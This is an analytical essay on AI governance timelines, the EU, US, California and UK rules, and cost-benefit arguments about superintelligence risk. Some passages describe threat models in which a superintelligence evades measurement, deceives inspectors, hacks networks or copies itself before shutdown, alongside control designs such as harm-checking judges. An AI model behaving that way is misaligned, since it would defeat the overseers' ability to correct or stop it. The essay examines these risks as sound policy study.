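AI also lacks the advantage that helped the biologists most in 1974, when the people who wanted a pause were the ones who would have to observe it and gave up little by waiting a few months. Druzin and colleagues recall that an open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers to pause for six months, but no pause followed. The signatories included prominent researchers, but no single funder could make the companies pause, and each company had reason to think a rival would carry on.

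### Europe: a binding law with moving dates

How long it took to get a binding law on AI depends on the starting date. The first one came fifty-five years after 1970, when Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and about eleven years after the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues. Fifty-five years is longer than any international limit in the table took, except the climate limit dated from Arrhenius.

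That first general law was the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. New technology can overtake a law that is slow to pass, but in this case the negotiations were still under way, and legislators used them to add the missing rules.

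The current dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the last row, from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed some of its dates.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| First bans apply, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | 3.8 |
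| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Enforcement of those rules begins | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | 6.6 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 (first planned for August 2027) | 7.3 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities must comply | August 2030 | 9.3 |

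The postponement went quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026) reports that Parliament passed it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring and credit would have applied. The official reasons were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that would assess the systems. Europe had spent three years legislating and still passed the law before it had the institutions to run it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels merely bought itself time.

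People disagree about how much of this applies to superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, though they note that it requires a way to switch off high-risk systems. That requirement is in the part the EU postponed. They are a little too harsh on the rules for general-purpose models, because a code of practice for the most capable ones, published in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks companies should assess. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined. Druzin and colleagues make the same complaint about the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024, the first binding international treaty on AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general.

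### California: a weaker law in less than two years

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was closer to the concerns of people who fear superintelligence. It aimed to reduce catastrophic harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", a phrase that Druzin and colleagues quote. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

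A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. Since January 2026 large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of danger. The law leaves out the earlier bill's requirements to keep a shutdown capability and hire auditors. So California had a binding law on catastrophic AI risk within two years of the first bill. The gene-splicing guidelines came about as long after the biologists' moratorium, while the first bans on CFC sprays came four years after the first call for them. California's law mostly requires disclosure instead of particular precautions, but that may still lay the groundwork for a stricter law, which would need evidence such as incident reports.

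### Washington and London: promises with deadlines

American federal policy has both moved and reversed faster than Europe's. President Biden issued an executive order on AI standards in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Newsday (2026) reported that less than two weeks earlier Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

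The White House Accord followed on 29 September 2026. In it, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration calls it an accord on "Super Intelligence", which is misleading for anyone who uses the word in Bostrom's sense. On the same day, Trump made the phrase the government's preferred name for AI in general (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

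The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some on 3 December in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish.

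Three months from signature to the first deadline is very fast compared with the other cases in the table. But the companies gave up little, and it is easier to verify that they have hired an auditor than to verify what the auditor finds. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised President Biden in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models before release. The accord will matter more if it becomes the basis for a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding, much as Asilomar's voluntary principles led to the guidelines of 1976. The biologists' rules gained force within sixteen months because a funder could withhold money. The American government would need a similar way to enforce the accord, perhaps through its own contracts with these companies.

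Britain has chosen the slowest route in the table, international agreement, and wants to take it quickly. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. It has four parts:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
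- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a domestic AI law will wait until after the international talks, although Parliament has been pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Usually, domestic rules come first. The United States banned CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol, which gave its companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. If the G20 agrees on a compact within the year, it will almost certainly be a political declaration, since G20 agreements do not bind members in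 law. The closest precedent in the table would then be the 1992 climate convention, which gave governments a shared aim and a place to meet thirteen years before the first binding limits took effect.

### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few for an average, and people compare them partly because they are famous. Cases become famous by succeeding, as Montreal and Asilomar did, or by being very large, so less dramatic failures get left out. Workers in American plants were dying from the lead additive for petrol in 1924, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, didn't stop until 2021. Adding a few cases like that would lengthen the typical lead time considerably. The starting dates are also a matter of judgement, as the Arrhenius example shows.

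People can study only the dangers they survived. The world went twenty-five years without a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and survived, with some luck during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A late rule was still much better than none, because people were still alive to write it. Governments were even able to tighten a weak ozone treaty twice in five years, while the harm was still reversible. If a superintelligent system escapes human control even once, there may be nobody left to write the rules, and the harm may be irreversible.

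The earlier dangers, such as CFCs and asteroids, also could not act to evade measurement or control. AI models may be able to, and the White House Accord already calls for internal controls meant to stop them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". AI might also shorten lead times by helping officials draft rules and inspect code, which the bomb could never do. But it might deceive inspectors too. Iraq's scientists did so for years with only human intelligence, and the inspectors learned how much they had missed only after Iraq had lost a war.

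## Would decades or centuries of preparation be enough?

Decades of preparation could be enough if people used them well, but even centuries would not guarantee safety. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so it may come before governments finish a twenty-year plan. Some of the work cannot start until something close to superintelligence exists, and some never ends because the system must still be governed after it arrives. Usable time, meaning the years in which preparation moves forward, can also be much shorter than calendar time.

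### Two clocks

As a toy calculation, suppose superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already, and governments need twenty years to get rules and institutions ready. The chance that it does not arrive during those twenty years is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance that it arrives before governments are ready. If they start ten years late, they need thirty years without an arrival, and the chance that superintelligence comes first rises to 45 per cent.

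The 2 per cent figure is illustrative but plausible. It implies a 78 per cent chance of arrival by 2100, close to the 80 per cent that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for a demanding form of AGI. Other figures give very different results.

| Chance of arrival each year | Years of work needed | Superintelligence comes first, if work starts now | The same, if work starts ten years late |
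|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 | 88 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 64 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 50 | 64 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 20 | 33 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 5 | 10 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 20 | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |

Starting a twenty-year task ten years late increases the risk that superintelligence arrives before the task is done. The increase is largest, at roughly fifteen percentage points, when the yearly chance of arrival is about 4 per cent. If the yearly chance is much higher, superintelligence usually arrives before anybody finishes, and if it is much lower, even late starters usually finish in time. At a yearly chance of one in a thousand, which means an average wait of a thousand years, the delay adds only one percentage point.

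The calculation so far assumes that every calendar year produces a full year of work. Suppose that only one in four does, because funding lapses, governments lose interest, or researchers study designs that nobody ends up building. The twenty-year task then takes eighty years. If superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives before the task is finished rises from 33 to 80 per cent. One in four may be too optimistic, since more than half a century passed between Good's proposal and the first binding rules.

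In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. Since 2040 is only about thirteen years away, even a successful delay would leave too little time for a twenty-year task.

The calculation crudely assumes that superintelligence would arrive without warning. Governments might see the danger growing and hurry, which would strengthen the optimists' case.

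### The example of aircraft

Nobody proved in advance that airliners would be safe. Engineers built them, investigated the crashes and changed the designs, and meanwhile governments set up inspectors, pilots' licences and air traffic control. LeCun expects AI to become safe in much the same way. He told TIME that airliners needed decades of fine tuning. In a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI alignment today to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

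Aviation's safety record partly supports him. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says that about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, and that deaths per kilometre travelled took fifty years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Safety technology sometimes spreads faster. LeCun (2026) recalls that cars had automatic emergency braking based on neural networks within a few years of the breakthrough behind it, and that Europe has since made such systems mandatory.

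But the decades of work that made flying safe came after the first flight. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, and someone who set out in 1920 to make its engine safe would have had no engine to test. LeCun's comparison therefore suggests that decades are enough only if they begin once the machine exists, and that a head start before then may count for little. Yet Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, much less time than it took to make airliners safe. He answers that engineers will build guardrails into such systems from the beginning, making them safe by construction.

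Aviation engineers also learned from fatal crashes, as TIME's editors pointed out in a note beneath his remark. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators raised wreckage from the seabed, pumped water into another Comet's cabin until it burst, and traced the failures to metal fatigue. Later airliners were safer as a result. The comparison works much better for weaker AI systems, whose failures people can survive and study. It works for superintelligence to the extent that superintelligence fails in the same ways as weaker systems.

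### Checkpoints

A different reason for confidence is that disaster would require a whole series of bad decisions, and people could stop at any of them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and set it out in steps:

1. A superintelligence can threaten humanity only after the world has passed several checkpoints.
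2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, chiefly through malicious use.

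Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before superintelligence exists from those after, and have little faith in the later ones. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other places before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do serious damage.

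They think better of the checkpoint before anyone builds the system, but it makes two demands. People have to recognise a dangerous system in time, although new abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly and developers understand little of how their models work. Then everyone who could build it has to agree not to, and the failed pause of 2023 is a bad sign. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for that pause.)

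However, they treat too many decisions as ones that must wait until superintelligence exists. Governments can decide decades in advance, while AI systems are still weaker, whether to connect AI to nuclear weapons or how much control to give it over a power grid. Such decisions would not stop a superintelligence that could hack its way in, but a weapon with no network connection is much harder to hack. The argument's greater weakness is that it shows only that people would be able to stop, which everyone who signed the call for a pause also believed.

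### Why the years may go unused

Preparation for a distant danger is easy to put off because each delay adds little risk. In the toy model, a minister who delays the start by a year raises the chance that superintelligence comes first by about 1.3 percentage points. Ten ministers in a row could each find that increase acceptable, but together they would raise the chance by twelve points.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh made a similar point in a comment on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2026), three philosophers' analysis of how humanity might survive AI. She argued that if the danger builds gradually, no single year of development will obviously trigger alarm. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that politics works this way. They add that every year of development also makes later danger more likely, because companies and households build AI into whatever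 they do and it becomes harder to give up.

Those who do start early may have little to work on. Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about this. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests, and they resolve to find an owl's egg. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. An elder replies that taming an owl and finding an egg both sound very difficult, so they should begin with the egg. Most of the flock flies off to search. The two or three sparrows who stay behind discover that taming is extremely hard to work out with no owl to practise on. They keep trying because they fear the others will return with an egg before they have an answer, and Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

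The fable is a warning to start early, but it also contains the best argument for waiting. Bostrom has since tried to put numbers on that argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which divides safety work into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and developing theory. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, restrain it and use it to help with the work, so progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then drops back to the earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

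On these assumptions, the most valuable delay is a pause of some months or a few years just after AGI becomes possible. In many of his scenarios, it would even be better to reach AGI sooner, because the productive stage would start earlier. The rates are necessarily guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. But if he is even roughly right, some of the work can't be done in advance, however long the head start. Suppose two of the twenty years of preparation need the real system. Governments that began a century ahead would still have two years of work left when it arrived, and they could finish in time only if developers were willing to wait or takeoff was slow.

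Competition can use up the remaining time. Governments that start early might agree on a ban, but it would have to last as long as the danger does. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles:

- there is no agreement that AI threatens humanity's existence;
- governments and companies badly want what it can do;
- whoever wins the race collects much of the reward, while everybody shares the risk.

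It is also unclear what a ban should cover. If only AGI were banned, people would argue over which systems count as AGI, and the most radical ban the three consider would outlaw programming languages.

They think accidents could bring about a ban, and mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship. But small accidents rarely persuade anyone, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone might leave few survivors to agree to a ban. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet there is no prospect of a ban on cars. The philosophers accept the uncomfortable implication that safety work that prevents a medium-sized accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed. They want people to be ready to use accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't want anyone to cause one.

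Ord is more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he takes the view that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. Precedent is better evidence that such a treaty is possible than that it would last permanently. The partial ban on nuclear tests, one of the great successes of arms control, is only sixty-three years old.

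### A proof that perfect control is impossible

Preparation would be futile if nobody could control a superintelligence even in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that this is the case, using a mathematical proof. The proof relies on a result that Turing published in 1936 about the halting problem, the task of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no general method can do this correctly for every program and input.

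The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program, T, and an input for it. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. So anyone could find out whether T stops by giving the new program to the harm checker, and could do the same for every other program.
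5. Turing proved that no method can do this. Therefore the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can run any program a computer can run, that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of the things it can do harms people. These assumptions are fairly plausible, but the demands on the checker are much harder to accept. It has to handle every possible program, never make a mistake and always finish. It also must not be too cautious, because the paper defines containment as stopping the system when there is reason to expect harm and letting it act otherwise. A checker that stopped every program it could not confirm was safe would not meet this definition, even though nobody would be hurt.

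The proof also doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to check. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to check, even though no method can check all programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result but argue that engineers should start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, rather than build an arbitrary system and then try to find out whether it is safe. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

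One design by Melo and colleagues puts a second program, a judge, between the AI and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless stock reply instead. This works for any AI that is certain to finish its calculation. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. An agent that runs the network in a loop may never finish, so they would add a limit on the number of steps.

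The difficulty remains, though, because somebody still has to write a judge that detects harm. Nobody could instead test the AI on every possible input, because an input of only 300 bits, about the length of a short phrase, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They note that engineers already prove some limited programs correct, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence limited in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The proof does not settle this disagreement, which is about how useful a restricted system can be.

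The paper's example, the busy beaver, now supports both sides. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes more symbols before stopping than any other program of its size, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016 there were about forty candidates with just five internal states that nobody had managed to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every one with a computer-checked proof. A problem with no general solution can therefore have solvable cases, including hard ones. But the proof came thirty-five years after the winning program was discovered, and any useful AI system is vastly more complicated than a machine with five states. Extra decades cannot overturn Turing's theorem, though they could help engineers learn to build powerful systems of a kind that people can check.

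### Governing after arrival

Even if everything is ready on the day superintelligence arrives, people will have to keep it under control every year after that. If control has a 1 per cent chance of failing beyond repair each year, the chance that it lasts a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, people would need to keep the yearly risk below about one in 950, and for a thousand years, below about one in 9,500.

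Cappelen and colleagues consider a horizon of a few thousand years and describe four ways humanity might survive that long, which they call survival stories. In the first, a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat. In the second, a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into AI that powerful. In the third, alignment, powerful systems exist but have no goals that lead them to destroy people. In the fourth, oversight, some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

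The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where one head is enough to save humanity. They calculate the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as disasters. The percentages below are their examples of what different people might believe.

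| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Believer in alignment | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 22 |
| Believer in a ban | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 48 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 66 |

Even someone who gives each survival story a 50 per cent chance is left with a 6 per cent chance of disaster. The figures are assumptions, not findings, but they make it harder to be vaguely confident, because an optimist has to say which story will save us and how likely it is.

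A long time horizon weakens the oversight story most. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor who may miss a warning or a switch that may jam. AI could help improve the safeguards, but its dangerous abilities would sometimes outpace them, and there would be many such periods over thousands of years. Success also creates risk, because as long as the systems remain safe, developers will be tempted to make them more powerful.

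Critics replied in the same journal. Rory Svarc observed that countries have conflicting goals and seek power without inevitably destroying one another. The philosophers respond that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, which people and a superintelligence would not be. They add that over thousands of years countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. That is a fair answer, but it weakens the case for treating AI as special, since almost any danger looks fatal over thousands of years. Leonard Dung described a scenario the philosophers had left out, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the friendly ones restrain the rest. The three agree to add it and accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt the true figure is much lower.

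The compounding assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. Airlines cut their risk a hundredfold in fifty years, which amounts to halving it every seven and a half years. If the risk of losing control began at 1 per cent a year and fell at that pace, the chance of never losing control would be about 89 per cent. But airlines improved by learning from thousands of deaths, and people cannot learn from a failure that ends their control for good. They would have to learn from near misses and from the failures of weaker systems.

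### What waiting costs

Although time to prepare is useful, Bostrom objects to waiting for centuries because about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could perhaps cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people alive today have forty years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is a little over forty.

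This figure covers only people already alive and rests on the assumption that a superintelligence that doesn't kill them will cure them. In Bostrom's more detailed models, some delay is usually best unless the risk is low, and he notes that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

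Waiting is risky even for those who care mostly about future generations, because another catastrophe may destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI, and finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. As Bostrom summarises the paper's rule, people should keep waiting as long as the proportional rate at which safety improves is higher than the rate of risk from other civilisation-ending catastrophes.

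Suppose superintelligence launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of going disastrously wrong, research halves that risk every twenty years, and other dangers have a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation each year. The chance of a good outcome is then 80 per cent for a launch today and peaks at 92 per cent for a launch in fifty-seven years. It falls to 82 per cent after two hundred years and 37 per cent after a thousand. If the other dangers were ten times smaller, the best launch date would be about 120 years away. With numbers like these, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few decades, and waiting for centuries makes sense only if the world is otherwise very safe.

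Decades or centuries of preparation might be enough. A world that could keep a ban on superintelligence for two centuries would probably also be good at avoiding nuclear war. But Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarian rule, or that a temporary pause might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended.

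Governments also do not reliably become wiser with time, or even survive. Of the five great powers that settled the borders of Europe in 1815, only Britain still has roughly the same form of government. Prussia and the Austrian Empire no longer exist, and revolutions have overthrown governments in France and Russia more than once. If a ban on superintelligence collapsed along with the states that had signed it, their successors might race to build superintelligence with fewer safeguards than today's governments would insist on.

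## Does the size of the harm justify action even if the probability is low?

A small chance of an enormous harm can justify action, but only if the action lowers that chance by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. People who want early work on superintelligence usually stress the size of the harm. How far a policy would reduce the risk matters just as much, and nobody has managed to measure that. Some prominent researchers also no longer think the probability is low. In autumn 2026, one put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and another put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10 per cent.

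### The basic calculation

The argument for action uses expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If superintelligence had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight million. Either everyone would die or no one would, but the average can be compared with the expected deaths from more ordinary dangers. A programme that cut the risk by 1 per cent, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

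To weigh lives against costs, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this value for 2025. At this value, 80,000 lives are worth about $1.1 trillion.

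| Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved, worldwide | Value | Expected lives saved, Americans only | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 million | $114 trillion | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| 1 per cent | 80,000 | $1.1 trillion | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| A ten-thousandth | 800 | $11 billion | 34 | $480 million |
| A millionth | 8 | $114 million | 0.34 | $5 million |

A programme's value is proportional to the share of the risk it removes. Removing only a ten-thousandth of the risk is worth $11 billion to the world, or $480 million to a government that counts only Americans, and many programmes cost more than that. Because the calculation multiplies the risk reduction by the number of deaths, overestimating either one a hundredfold inflates the value a hundredfold. Someone guessing at the effect of a research grant or a treaty could easily be wrong by that much, though they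 are unlikely to be that wrong about the world's population.

### How low should the bar be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the rate nearer 1 in 100. The engineers were about right, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

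Price thinks a danger to the whole species calls for a stricter standard, and suggests that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and people might build the first superintelligence only once. Still, a 1 in 10 million chance of eight billion deaths comes to 800 expected deaths, which may be enough to justify action.

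Price argues that the rule also shifts the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction must be nearly certain that it is wrong. Similarly, a hospital's emergency department admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because mistakenly sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price was answering a dismissive editorial in *Nature*, and his rule works well against dismissal. It is much less useful for setting a budget, because a risk can be worth examining without being worth spending a billion dollars on.

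In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the futurist Martin Ford suggested applying something like Dick Cheney's "1 per cent doctrine" to advanced AI. Cheney, then the American vice-president, reportedly said in 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. Ford meant only that people should take the danger seriously, even if the odds in the near future were very low. Following the doctrine literally would mean treating a small risk as a hundred times more likely than it is and ignoring the harm that the response might do. Critics link it to the invasion of Iraq, which America justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons that turned out not to exist.

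Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), depends on counting people who do not exist yet. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, the future would contain 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. On these figures, almost any reduction in existential risk would do more good than almost anything else a government could do.

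### How much would it be worth spending?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, left future people out and asked what a selfish population should pay. He took inspiration from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its national income (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. For his baseline he assumed that:

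- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, once, in ten years' time;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million.

If people spend *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ. Jones then looked for the level of spending at which the loss from giving up another dollar of consumption would equal the value of the added safety.

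| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 per cent |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 per cent |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 per cent |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 per cent |
| The risk is 0.1 per cent | Nothing |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In most of those runs, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

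The percentages look too high even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of an $85,000 income every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft seems to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If it counted the cost of all ten, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending at the baseline would be zero. His simpler estimate is sounder. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk would be worth $100,000 a person, or about 12 per cent of GDP a year for a decade, but nobody knows how to spend money in a way that would eliminate it.

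Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, called the paper "admirably bold" but doubted several of its foundations. Covid was visibly killing people and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear, whereas for AI both the harm and the cost are unclear. He noted that the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting climate change, a danger with more predictable trends. He also asked whether a country can choose its spending on safety separately from how intensively it develops AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development.

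### The probabilities people give

Researchers' estimates are mostly well above 1 in 1,000. Jones reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the averages exceeded 10 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts.

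In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He gave this estimate, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, after a colleague resigned over similar fears. Hubinger considers the current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

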